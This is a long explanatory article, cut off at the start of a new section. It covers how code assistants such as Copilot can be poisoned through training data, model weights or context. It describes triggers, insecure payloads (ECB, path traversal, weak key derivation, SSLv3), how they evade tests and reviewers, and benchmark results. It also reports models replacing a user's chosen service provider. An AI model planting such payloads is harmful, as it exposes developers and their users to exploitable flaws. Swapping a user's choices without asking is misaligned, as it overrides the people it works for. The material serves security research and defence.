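# Poisoned and biased code assistants: how well insecure suggestions that still work can be hidden

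## How code assistants learn, and how training data can be poisoned

A code assistant uses a language model to suggest or write code inside a developer's tools. The best-known example is GitHub Copilot. In its simplest form, it shows a few grey words or lines after the cursor, which the developer can accept with a key press or ignore by typing on. Newer forms take an instruction in English and change many files. In both cases, the model learned to program largely from published code, and almost anyone can publish code. An attacker could therefore publish examples that teach the model to suggest insecure code, hoping that developers will accept it. Researchers call this data poisoning.

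### From public code to the editor

Suppose a developer is writing a line of Python that sets up AES, a standard cipher, and Copilot suggests the encryption mode. One option is ECB, which encrypts each block of data separately. Identical blocks look identical after encryption, so an eavesdropper learns something about the content. Schuster, Song and colleagues point out in *You Autocomplete Me* (2020) that programmers still use ECB.

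That word is a prediction. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and given the tokens so far it assigns a probability to every possible next one. The assistant picks a likely token, appends it and repeats. The model's weights, often billions of numbers, determine the probabilities. Training adjusts the weights, passage after passage, to lower the quantity

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

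where $x_t$ is the $t$-th token of the training text and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The sum is small when the model gave a high probability to whatever token really came next. Nothing in it refers to whether the code is correct, let alone safe. If ninety-five programmers out of a hundred chose a sound mode in much the same situation and five chose ECB, the lowest loss goes to a model that gives ECB about 5%. Add forty-five more passages with ECB and the best prediction becomes 50 in 145, or about 34%. (These numbers are invented, and a real model generalises across contexts that are only roughly alike, so the effect of adding files is much harder to predict.) Data poisoning is at bottom an attempt to move that fraction.

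Pre-training is the first and largest round of training. In its February 2024 FAQ, GitHub said Copilot was trained on natural-language text and source code from public sources, "including code in public repositories on GitHub". More training follows. According to GitHub's October 2025 post *The road to better completions*, engineers gave a new model for completing lines of code "mid-training" on public and internal code from nearly ten million repositories in more than 600 programming languages.

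The next step was fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights by the same method, but on a smaller, chosen set of examples, to fit the model to one job. Here the job was to write code that fits between the code above the cursor and the code below it. General chat models tended to repeat the code above or overwrite the code below, so GitHub used synthetic examples to train the model not to do this.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces suggestions, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. GitHub rewarded code that compiles, follows the project's style, stays on task, saves effort and uses modern interfaces. An early version padded its completions with comments because the scoring favoured length, so the engineers added a penalty. Security is not among the criteria GitHub names, although rewarding modern interfaces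 should discourage some obsolete and unsafe ones. The company's automated tests don't obviously cover security either. They check whether a project still builds and passes its unit tests with the suggestion in place, and a program that uses ECB can pass because it still encrypts and decrypts data correctly.

Code assistants no longer learn only from public repositories. Copilot's next edit suggestions, for example, predict the next change a developer will make nearby, including in lines already written. GitHub explained in November 2025 that it first tried to train the model for this feature on pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues review before merging), but the resulting model tended not to edit unfinished code. GitHub then recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers. Later versions of this small model learned partly from examples that larger models had generated, and a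 large reasoning model graded their output during reinforcement learning.

By the time the developer reaches the unfinished AES line, the model's weights are fixed. The context, which is the text that the assistant gathers and sends to the model, changes from one request to the next. It includes the code around the cursor and often more. According to ZenML's *Building GitHub Copilot*, a software vendor's second-hand summary, one of the most useful early improvements was to add similar text from the developer's other open tabs. Customers have some control over the context. Since September 2026, the Copilot app and command-line tool have applied "content exclusions", a setting that GitHub (2026) says keeps sensitive code out of the context. The model's reply then passes through filters before the grey word appears. The September 2026 version of GitHub's page about model hosting mentions one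 filter for text that matches public code, which applies only in some configurations, and others for harmful or offensive content.

An agent repeats this loop many times for a single request. GitHub (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model it added to Copilot in September, plans and validates as it works and confirms its results before declaring a task done. Agents are also trained differently. Microsoft's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash Model Card* reports that this small model for Copilot was trained on about two million synthetic agentic tasks, then with reinforcement learning in more than 150,000 environments.

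For security, line completion and agents differ mostly in what reaches the human. Line completion shows one short suggestion to a person who is already looking at that line. An agent reads more files, any of which could contain an attacker's text, and hands over a finished change that may run to hundreds of lines. Working this way is now common. GitHub's annual survey, as reported in the Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding*, found that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March.

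### Where an attacker can get in

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. It requires less access than any other way of manipulating an assistant's model. The attacker has to get files into the training set, but doesn't need access to the company, the training run or the victim's editor. Schuster and colleagues observe that a completion model learns from thousands of repositories, each with an owner who can change its files. People who assemble training sets often choose repositories by their number of GitHub stars. Any user can award stars, and when the study appeared, 600 could put a repository among the top 5,000 for Python. However, the attacker doesn't see which files the company kept, and the model also learns from everyone else's files, which can weaken the effect of hers.

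Model poisoning requires access to the model's weights. Someone who trains a model on another company's behalf, runs the server where training happens, or ships the model inside an editor plug-in can train it further on bad examples or edit the weights directly. Far fewer people have this access, but they have more control because they decide what the last round of training contains. Their changes may also be harder to trace. Schuster and colleagues point out that a software company can usually trace each line of a product's code to the person who committed it and the colleague who reviewed it, while weights change with every round of training and typically have no such history.

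Context manipulation changes neither the model's training nor its weights. The attacker instead needs to get text into what the assistant reads when it makes a suggestion, for instance through a file in a project that the developer has downloaded. The effect ends when that text leaves the context, and it reaches only people whose assistant has read it, whereas a poisoned model has the same fault for every customer. Context manipulation also happens later than poisoning, when the model is already in use, and the attacker can influence only the model's input. The attacker in the poisoning experiments of Schuster and colleagues had no access to that input once the model was in use.

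### A comment, a file path and a success rate

An attacker who poisons a model wants it to keep working well for nearly everyone, because otherwise the vendor may never release it. So she ties the bad behaviour to a trigger, a feature of the input that makes the poisoned model suggest the insecure code she chose. That code is the payload, which several papers call the bait.

Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025), in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, give an example with Flask, a Python toolkit for websites. Every source file at some company opens with the same comment about terms of use. That comment is the trigger. The attacker never has to insert it, since the victims' own files already contain it, and by choosing the trigger she also chooses the victims. When a developer there writes a routine that serves images, the poisoned model completes it with the function `flask.send_file`,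 where `flask.send_from_directory` would have confined visitors to one folder. The site works and the images load. A visitor who asks for a suitably altered path, however, may receive files that were never meant to leave the server. (Schuster and colleagues use "trigger" a little differently, for the place in the code where a programmer makes the risky choice, and treat the marks that identify a particular victim separately.)

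The attack success rate is the share of triggered requests in which the model suggests the payload. If researchers give the model 200 unfinished files containing the trigger comment and it suggests the payload in 80, the rate is 40%. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how successes were counted. Some experiments count only the model's first suggestion, while others count the payload anywhere in the top five or ten, which gives higher rates. The rate should also be compared with that of an unpoisoned model, which will sometimes suggest the same insecure call because its training data includes real code that uses it.

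A static analyser, which checks code for known faults without running it, might catch the Flask line. Some analysers look for bad patterns, such as the name of the ECB mode in a call to a cipher. Others follow a value through the program, from the web request where a stranger can set it to the function that opens a file. A company can run such a tool on training files before training, or on the model's suggestions afterwards. Rubel and colleagues think that scanning the training files easily removes poisoned ones that spell out the payload, so more recent attacks try to avoid spelling it out. Running the training files would be a poor substitute for scanning them because, as Schuster and colleagues note, defenders have no effective way to test whether the code in a training file executes correctly.

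Analysers and researchers label the faults they find with numbers from the Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Each entry describes a type of weakness. (A flaw in a specific product gets a CVE number, from a separate list.) The Flask example is CWE-22, path traversal. ECB usually goes under CWE-327, the use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm. A CWE number doesn't measure how much harm the fault would do in a given program.

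### What GitHub discloses about Copilot

Copilot no longer runs on a single model. GitHub's hosting page of September 2026 lists 28 entries from six developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. GitHub warns that Moonshot's Kimi models, whose weights are public, may be "less aligned" than the others, with "an elevated risk of geographic bias", and tells customers to run their own evaluations before enabling them. The line-up changes so fast that a measurement of how easily one Copilot model picks up a bad habit can go out of date within months. GitHub (2026) scheduled six models for withdrawal on 1 September in one notice, and by mid-November Copilot had added two new OpenAI models, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol arrive in GitHub Copilot*. Since October, customers have also been able to choose Copilot Fusion, which may have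 one model draft an answer and another review it, so more than one model may shape a single suggestion.

GitHub has become less specific about the model that finishes lines. GitHub's *Copilot code completion now uses the GPT-4.1 Copilot model* (2025) identified it as GPT-4.1 Copilot, an extension of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with extra training data and reinforcement learning from user feedback. In May 2026, GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) said that GPT-4.1 would be removed from all of Copilot, including completions, on 1 June, and suggested GPT-5.5 instead. The September hosting page names no model for inline suggestions. It says only that they run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, for business and enterprise plans and on the servers of a company called Fireworks AI for free and student users.

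GitHub has said more about its training data, and it changed its policy this year. On 25 March 2026 it said that its first models came from "a mix of publicly available data and hand-crafted code samples", that it had added interaction data from Microsoft employees over the past year, and that it would next add such data from its own employees. It also said that from 24 April it would train on interaction data from individual subscribers on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opted out. The September hosting page adds the newer Max plan to that group. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt.

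Interaction data includes the code and comments around the cursor, file names, the repository's structure, the suggestions a user accepted or changed, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the stored files, but a snippet that Copilot processes while someone works in a private repository may enter the training data. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), Microsoft and other affiliates may also train on this material, outside model providers may not use it for their own independent training, and opting out stops only future collection.

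GitHub presents the change as a matter of quality and privacy and does not discuss its consequences for poisoning. Individual users now supply training examples by typing, accepting suggestions and rating them, so an attacker with enough accounts could try to poison the data this way as well as through public repositories. This is an inference from the policy, which does not show that such an attempt would survive GitHub's processing. But the filters GitHub describes there look for sensitive personal data, not planted code.

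GitHub calls its collection of nearly ten million repositories "curated" without listing them or giving the rule for inclusion. In these posts and policies, it does not say whether it screens training files for insecure code or signs of poisoning, or how much weight it gives interaction data relative to public code. For the large models from other developers, the commitments on the hosting page cover the handling of customers' prompts but not which code the models were trained on. An outsider therefore cannot work out what share of the training data a planted file would make up, and both Schuster's group and Rubel's ran their poisoning experiments on models they could train themselves.

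## Why an attacker wants insecure code that still works

After getting a payload into an assistant's suggestions, an attacker still needs a developer or an agent to keep the code, the project's tests to pass with it in place, and the company to release the program before there is anything to attack. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) explains why this favours code that works: people easily find and discard generated code that is functionally wrong, but they often miss weaknesses in working code, especially if they know little about security. The evidence for these claims is uneven.

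(The code only has to work in the victim's program. The files that Schuster and colleagues planted in their training data had to parse, but the team let them malfunction because nobody would ever run them.)

### From the editor to the test suite

Peng and colleagues assert that developers discard faulty code, but don't measure it. The claim is hard to doubt for code that crashes or fails to build, since developers notice those failures without looking for them. Agents discard such code more mechanically because they run it themselves. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, follow one session in which Moonshot's model Kimi K3 rebuilt a missing Java file. The model compiled the project and wrote its own checks, then expanded them from 27 to 33 after it found and fixed a bug with corrupt archives. A payload that broke the build would be unlikely to survive this process.

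Developers and agents often repair faulty code instead of discarding it, and a repaired payload may still be insecure. Repairs can also add a weakness. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), agents wrote programs that implement network protocols. Attacks on the HTTP programs written by one model, MiniMax-2.5, succeeded 25% of the time when the agent had no tests to work with and 42% when it did, although the programs in the second group passed all their functional tests. The rate was 25% again in another set-up, so the increase may not mean much. The main benefit of working code for an attacker is not having to depend on how someone else repairs it.

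Tests check only the behaviour someone thought to specify. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 186 features from real Python projects, each of which a human programmer had first written insecurely and a later commit had fixed. The features have an average of 66.9 functional tests and 3.5 security tests, and the security tests come from the commit that made the fix. Until then, the insecure version had passed. The researchers kept a case only if the insecure version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and they dropped fixes that came without new tests. The collection therefore shows that working but insecure code gets into real projects, but it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary tests catch a weakness.

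Tests miss these faults because many weaknesses appear only on input that no ordinary user would send. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) therefore distinguishes functional correctness, which concerns the intended relation between input and output, from security correctness, which concerns confidentiality, integrity and availability under attack.

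*When Talk Isn't Code* gives a clear example in its network experiments, where long messages travel in fragments that the receiving program has to put back together. Three programs by the model Kimi-2.6 sorted the fragments by position and joined them without checking for overlaps. All three passed the full public test suite, yet 8 of 9, 8 of 9 and 6 of 7 conclusive attacks on them succeeded. When the same model wrote programs with an overlap check in another set-up, at most 2 of 9 attacks succeeded. The model's notes on the protocol already contained the rule about overlaps, so the specification covered the dangerous input. The tests missed the flaw because they checked for correct reassembly but never checked that a program refused any input.

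### ECB and CBC under the same test

Some weaknesses, such as the ECB mode from the first section, don't need unusual input. A common alternative, CBC, mixes each block with the previous encrypted block. The Python code below encrypts a message of two identical blocks in both modes.

```python
from Crypto.Cipher import AES
from Crypto.Random import get_random_bytes
from Crypto.Util.Padding import pad, unpad

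key = get_random_bytes(16)

def encrypt_ecb(m):
    return AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB).encrypt(pad(m, 16))

def decrypt_ecb(c):
    return unpad(AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB).decrypt(c), 16)

def encrypt_cbc(m):
    iv = get_random_bytes(16)
    return iv + AES.new(key, AES.MODE_CBC, iv).encrypt(pad(m, 16))

def decrypt_cbc(c):
    return unpad(AES.new(key, AES.MODE_CBC, c[:16]).decrypt(c[16:]), 16)

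m = b"PAY ALICE 100.00" * 2                # two equal 16-byte blocks
assert decrypt_ecb(encrypt_ecb(m)) == m    # passes
assert decrypt_cbc(encrypt_cbc(m)) == m    # passes

c = encrypt_ecb(m)
print(c[:16] == c[16:32])                  # True
c = encrypt_cbc(m)
print(c[16:32] == c[32:48])                # False
```

Write $P_i$ for the $i$-th block of the message, $C_i$ for its encrypted form and $E_K$ for the cipher with key $K$. ECB computes

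$$C_i = E_K(P_i),$$

so equal blocks of plaintext always give equal blocks of ciphertext. An eavesdropper can tell that the same payment went out twice without being able to read either order. CBC computes

$$C_i = E_K(P_i \oplus C_{i-1}),$$

where $\oplus$ combines two blocks bit by bit and $C_0$ is a fresh random block, called `iv` in the code. Two equal blocks now look alike only if the encrypted blocks before them happen to match, which has a chance of about one in $2^{128}$.

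Both modes are exactly reversible for every key and every message, so any test of the form decrypt(encrypt(m)) = m will pass. Adding more of these tests can't help, because they don't check secrecy. A useful test would look for repeated blocks in the ciphertext. It takes one line, but a developer who knows to write it probably wouldn't have accepted ECB.

Using CBC doesn't guarantee security either. One of Schuster and colleagues' case studies, a real project called basicRAT, used CBC but didn't validate the ciphertext before decrypting it, which might let an attacker recover part of the message.

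Password-based encryption can go wrong with a single number:

```python
import hashlib
key = hashlib.pbkdf2_hmac("sha256", password, salt, 10)
```

This function turns a password into an encryption key by repeating a hash computation, here ten times. The repetition slows down someone who has stolen an encrypted file and is trying millions of likely passwords, because each guess requires every round. Schuster and colleagues cited 1,000 rounds as the recommended minimum at the time; with ten, each guess takes a hundredth of the computation. The right password still opens the file and a wrong one still fails, so the functional tests pass. The weak version also runs faster, so it would do better on a performance test.

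### Reaching production as an ordinary mistake

The features that Zhao and colleagues collected are direct evidence that insecure code can pass a project's tests and stay in the codebase for a time. They also show that people find such code, since every case comes from a fix. After the tests, reviewers, a static analyser or hired penetration testers may check the code before it reaches production, and any of them could catch the payload. Code that works passes functional tests almost by definition, but that doesn't tell us whether working also makes the payload harder to catch in the later checks.

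A payload is more likely to get past reviewers if it resembles mistakes programmers already make. Schuster and colleagues chose theirs with this in mind. One is SSLv3, an obsolete version of the protocol that protects web connections. Some parts of Python's standard library used it by default before 2016, and it is still common in old code. Its Python name, `PROTOCOL_SSLv3`, also looks much like `PROTOCOL_SSLv23`, which was the correct choice because, despite its name, it allowed only newer versions. A reviewer could easily miss the difference, and one who noticed it would have little reason to suspect an attack.

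Real projects already contain plenty of insecure code that can hide an attacker's suggestions. Two of the case-study projects, basicRAT and a music downloader called NetEase, misused cryptography before any attack. NetEase hard-coded a value where CBC needs a fresh random one. Schuster and colleagues thank an anonymous reviewer for noticing both faults.

An insecure line is harder to pass off as an ordinary mistake when it appears at many companies. A line that uses ECB mode looks like a developer's error at one company, but if it appears in the code of two hundred customers of the same assistant in the same month, somebody may suspect the assistant. An attacker who cares about this has a reason to restrict the payload to a few victims.

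### Scoring correctness and security together

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues observe that developers choose models largely from leaderboards, which rank them mainly by how often their code passes functional tests. (The observation comes from Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, a study of 32 models.) The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task passes every test. To estimate it, researchers generate $n$ samples for a task, count the number $c$ that pass, and average over the tasks:

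$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ samples, drawn without replacement from the $n$, are all failures. With $k = 1$, the expression inside the brackets reduces to $c/n$. A simpler estimate raises the observed failure rate to the power $k$ and subtracts the result from one, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) showed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that this estimate is consistently too low.

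For a joint score, let $b$ be the number of samples that pass the functional tests and the security tests, and put $b$ in place of $c$:

$$\text{func-sec@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-b}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

Suppose a model produces ten samples for one task. Eight pass the functional tests and five of those eight are also secure, so pass@1 is 0.8 and the joint score is 0.5. After an attacker manipulates the model, eight samples still pass but only one of them is secure, so pass@1 stays at 0.8 while the joint score falls to 0.1. A vendor who compared the two versions on functional tests alone would see no change.

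The choice of $k$ also affects how serious the drop looks. With $k = 5$, the joint score in this example falls from 0.996 to 0.5, which seems much less alarming because one secure sample among five counts as a success. A developer who is shown a single suggested line gets only one sample, so $k = 1$ is the better guide to her risk.

A study has to test the same samples for both functionality and security. If it reports only that eight of ten samples work and five are secure, the number that are both could be anywhere from three to five, because some of the secure samples may not work. Even code that does nothing passes every security test. Peng and colleagues criticise earlier studies that measured functionality on one set of tasks and security on another. The functional tasks were mostly algorithm puzzles, which seldom involve files, processes or sensitive data, so a model could do well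 on both sets and still write insecure code whenever a task required both functionality and security. The systematic review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) marks which security benchmarks also test correctness on the same outputs.

CWEval, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, has 119 tasks in five programming languages and covers 31 CWE types. Every task comes with two kinds of working reference solution, one secure and one that fails a security test. These pairs confirm that, for each task, an attacker could substitute insecure code that still passes the functional tests. The security tests run the program and check its behavior, including how long it takes, which memory it accesses and what happens to stored data. The prompts avoid words such as "safe" to imitate a user who isn't thinking about security.

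Santos de Moura and colleagues ran 32 models on CWEval, with 100 samples per task, for a total of 380,800 programs. They call code that passes the functional tests "functionally plausible" rather than correct, because a test suite never covers everything. Among the newest large models from each developer, the share of single attempts that passed the functional tests but were insecure ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no attacker involved. This share is the gap between the functional score and the joint score for function and security at $k = 1$.

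On larger tasks the gap can be far wider. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) sets 392 tasks in which a model writes the complete server side of a web application, and its exploits succeeded against around half of the applications that worked. Wu and colleagues built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. The six agents they tested passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but the best of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both functional and secure on only 25.1%. The Java file that Kimi K3 rebuilt passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because its default parser let an uploaded file specify which Java objects the server would create. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted parser for the same job and passed both sets of tests.

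Other recent results look much better. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, attempted 48 tasks. The code was functional in 94.2% of sessions and both functional and secure in 86.7%. The tasks probably explain much of the difference, because Wu and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases from public vulnerability records, favouring large repositories and fixes that changed many lines. None of these figures is an estimate of how much everyday code is insecure.

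In an experiment relevant to the invented example of ten samples, Wu and colleagues added one sentence to every task, asking for code that was secure as well as functional. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while its functional score fell by only 1.5 points. Two other models showed the same pattern, and a fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, barely improved. An attacker wants security to fall instead, with functionality again nearly unchanged.

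An attacker may not always get insecure code that still works. Claude Code's functional score dropped from 94.2% to 88.8% when it was asked for secure code, and Zhao and colleagues saw functionality fall by about 7 points when they gave agents security hints. Steering an assistant towards insecure code could reduce functionality less than these attempts to make code secure, since insecure code often just leaves out a check. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (2024), which steers assistants through a short comment in their input, reports that the manipulated code generally kept working, with some loss of functionality on certain assistants.

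On the tasks of Wu and colleagues, most working code is already insecure, so poisoning could make only a little more of it insecure. The benchmarks suggest that an attacker would gain more where assistants usually write secure code, or where she needs a particular weakness that she knows how to exploit.

### Finding the software, and cheaper ways in

A weakness in a released program is useful only to an attacker who can find the program and reach it. How hard this is depends on the payload. ECB helps someone who can see the encrypted data. A low iteration count helps someone who has already stolen a file or a password database, and SSLv3 helps someone on the network between the two ends of a connection. Any visitor to the website can try the path traversal flaw in the Flask example from the first section.

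Some invented numbers show how much the attacker's aim matters. Suppose 10,000 developers reach the trigger in a year. The assistant suggests the payload to 40% of them, 30% of those accept it, half of the accepted payloads survive review, and 5% of the survivors end up on a server that the attacker can find and reach. That leaves her with 30 victims:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.05 = 30.$$

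Now suppose the attacker is targeting one particular company, whose developers reach the trigger three times in the year. The expected number of payloads that survive there is $3 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.18$, and she would still have to find a way to reach the software. The first result may be acceptable to a criminal who will rob anyone, but the second makes this a poor plan for someone who needs that company and has no other way in.

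The objection is therefore strong for an attacker who targets one closed, internal system, but weaker for one who can scan public websites for any victim. It is also weaker for an intelligence service that already records network traffic, which can notice repeated ciphertext blocks without seeing the source code.

The search is also easier when the target is open source. Schuster and colleagues found that a few textual marks identify most of the files in many projects. In vj4, a platform for programming contests, the vast majority of files import one of two modules with the project's own name. An attacker could set the payload to trigger on such a mark and later read the public repository to see whether anyone had accepted the insecure suggestion. To check a private company's code, she would have to probe its systems.

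Even then, an attacker might do better to steal a developer's password or compromise a software package that the victim already installs. Either could give her access within days. A poisoned suggestion gives her access only after a vendor trains and releases the model, a developer accepts the code and a company ships it. The published costs don't settle which approach is better. *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* puts the cost of developing its attack at less than 10 US dollars, but that covers only the manipulation, not finding victims, waiting for them to release their products or exploiting the flaw.

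The objection seems right for a criminal who wants money soon, especially if the victim's accounts are weakly protected. It is less convincing for an attacker who can wait and badly wants to avoid blame. A company can cancel a stolen password once it notices the theft, and a malicious package usually contains code that has no innocent explanation. But a line of code that uses ECB encryption can stay in a product for years, and anyone who found it would first suspect the developer who accepted it. Being patient and needing deniability fit a state better than most criminals, though this is a judgement about motives. The experiments measure what a hypothetical attacker could achieve and can't establish that anyone would choose this route.

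An attacker whose payload acts immediately has less need for code that keeps working. If a suggestion installs a malicious package, for instance, the code only has to run once on the developer's machine, so it doesn't matter much if the feature later fails its tests.

An attacker's existing access can also make poisoning pointless. Schuster and colleagues point out that someone who controls a closed-source editor plug-in can put a backdoor in the plug-in itself, where outsiders can't readily inspect the code. If the plug-in is open source, somebody may notice the backdoor and remove it, so hiding the attack in the model's weights becomes more attractive.

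## Planted bias and the biases assistants already have

Code assistants write insecure code even when no attacker has tampered with them. They also favour some companies' services over others, and an irrelevant word in the request can change how secure their code is. A suggestion bias is a systematic preference for some coding choices over acceptable alternatives, whatever its cause. A planted bias is a suggestion bias that somebody introduced on purpose. Anyone investigating a suspicious assistant needs to know whether its bias was planted, because only a planted bias means there is an attacker to look for.

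It helps to separate four kinds of bias. An assistant may have learned an insecure habit from ordinary code, such as hashing passwords with the outdated function MD5. It may favour one supplier, for example by using Google's service in most of the speech recognition programs it writes. It may write less secure code when the request mentions an irrelevant topic, such as Tibet. Or someone may have deliberately steered it, for instance towards a software package they control. These cases can overlap. If a sponsor paid a vendor to make its assistant recommend the sponsor's cloud service, the planted preference would look much like an accidental one.

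### Habits learned from ordinary code

In an early study of how often code assistants suggest insecure code, *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested Copilot during its technical preview. They wrote 89 unfinished programs in which a naive completion could contain a known weakness, asked Copilot for up to 25 suggestions for each, and checked the results by hand or with CodeQL, GitHub's static analyser. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. For the 54 tasks that covered weaknesses on MITRE's list of the most dangerous ones, the rate was 44%, and it was higher in C (50%) than in Python (38%). Copilot's top-ranked suggestion was vulnerable in 24 of these 54 tasks.

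Password storage was among the worst areas. In two tasks that asked for a routine to register users, 35 of 40 suggestions were vulnerable, often because they used MD5 or a single round of a better hash function. In a third task, the file already imported bcrypt, a library for hashing passwords, and only 5 of 21 suggestions were vulnerable. We would expect this from a model that predicts likely code, since people who import bcrypt probably hash passwords more carefully than people who don't. Linking these results to particular habits in public code is a fairly safe inference, but Pearce and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data to confirm it.

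Nearby code had an even larger effect. For a task involving a database query, 6 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker's input changes the command sent to the database. When the researchers added a vulnerable function above the cursor, 17 of 18 suggestions were vulnerable, and when they added a secure one instead, none of 18 were. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that current agents still have this tendency. Every agent it tested on C and C++ projects wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure than when it was secure.

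The most quoted recent figures come from Veracode, a company that sells application security. According to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 coding tasks and found a security flaw in 45% of cases. Veracode's infographic *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) reported 44%. In its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), GPT-5.5 did best of the eleven new models, passing 68% of the security tests, while six of the eleven passed only 50–53%.

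These rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Veracode reports that models failed 85% of the time to prevent cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs code that a stranger typed into it. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found only 19% of Copilot's suggestions vulnerable to much the same fault. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Pearce and colleagues counted a suggestion as vulnerable only if it definitely contained the fault, and each team wrote its own tasks. Veracode tests four kinds of vulnerability in four programming languages, according to *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, a post by SamHouston (2026) on the company's forum. Its figures therefore describe how models handle a few known vulnerabilities, and the company gains when customers worry about AI-written code.

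Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an even higher figure from an academic analysis of 331,000 C programs written by nine models. It used formal verification (mathematical checks of how a program can behave) and found at least 62% of the programs vulnerable. C programmers must manage memory themselves, which leaves more room for mistakes than in most languages.

Studies also differ in which programs they count in the denominator. Pearce and colleagues didn't check whether the suggested code worked. *SoK* (2026), a survey of secure code generation, uses both the joint score from the previous section and a score for security among only the programs that work. In its test of a Qwen2.5 model on the CWEval benchmark, the samples fell into three groups of similar size: working and secure, working but insecure, and broken. Working but insecure code therefore made up roughly a third of all samples,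 or roughly half of the working ones.

Assistants in 2025 and 2026 still often make security mistakes on tasks chosen to invite them. The rates range from under a tenth of attempts, for Claude Code on the 48 tasks described in the previous section, to most of the working code on the hardest benchmarks. No source here measures the rate across everyday programming. This uncertainty helps an attacker, because an ECB call or an MD5 hash in a suggestion is weak evidence that anyone tampered with the model.

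### Preferences for particular providers

A preference for one company's service shows that an assistant can steer many developers toward the same choice without anyone noticing a fault, because the code works. Such a preference doesn't necessarily make the code insecure.

The main study of assistants' existing bias toward particular services is *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). One of the researchers had asked Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash to fix a program that used Dragonfly, a free tool for speech recognition. The model rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo only added the missing lines. To see whether this was typical, the team collected 30 kinds of task that usually need an outside service, such as sending email or hosting a website, and found at least five services for each. They created 17,014 prompts, ran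 them on seven models and got 591,083 usable responses.

Some prompts asked for new code and named no provider. For these, the team measured concentration with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. If $n$ providers appear in the responses for a job and $s_i$ is the share of uses that went to provider $i$, counting from the least used to the most used, the index is

$$G = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,s_i - \frac{n+1}{n}.$$

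The index is 0 when the model uses every provider equally often. If 91 of 100 responses use one provider and nine other providers get one response each, the index is 0.81. The median in the study was 0.80, so strong concentration was normal. Speech recognition was the most concentrated task, with an average of 0.91, and 98.6% of DeepSeek-V2.5's responses for that task used Google.

A high index doesn't establish that a preference is unfair, though, because a model that faithfully copied a market with one dominant supplier would also score high. The prompts also asked for "open-source services", which may have led the models to exclude some providers. Comparing the results with actual markets is therefore more informative. A market report gave Amazon 32% of cloud hosting and Microsoft's Azure 23%. Amazon appeared in more than 30% of the generated programs, close to its market share, but Azure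 appeared in only 2%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that data collection, processing and training may explain the gap, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the training data. A more mundane possibility is that companies that use Azure publish less of their code. Models learn from published code, whereas market share is based on what customers pay.

The other prompts supplied a program that already used some service and asked the model to debug it, translate it to Java, add tests, add a feature or remove unused code. The models replaced the service with another provider's in 11,582 cases, or 2.0%. Claude-3.5-Sonnet did so most often, at 3.9%. Most replacements happened during debugging and translation. Few happened when the model was adding tests or features, probably because those two tasks leave the existing code unchanged. Google's services were the most common replacements,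 at 14.9% of the cases, and Microsoft's were the most often replaced, at 11.5%.

An explicit instruction to keep the original service lowered the average rate of these replacements from about 30% to about 10% on a smaller set of prompts that included many known to cause them. General appeals for fairness raised the rate. For new code, the only prompt that clearly reduced concentration asked for several versions using different services.

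All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date. I expect newer models to have similar preferences, but the study can't show which companies they favour.

### Insecurity that varies with irrelevant words

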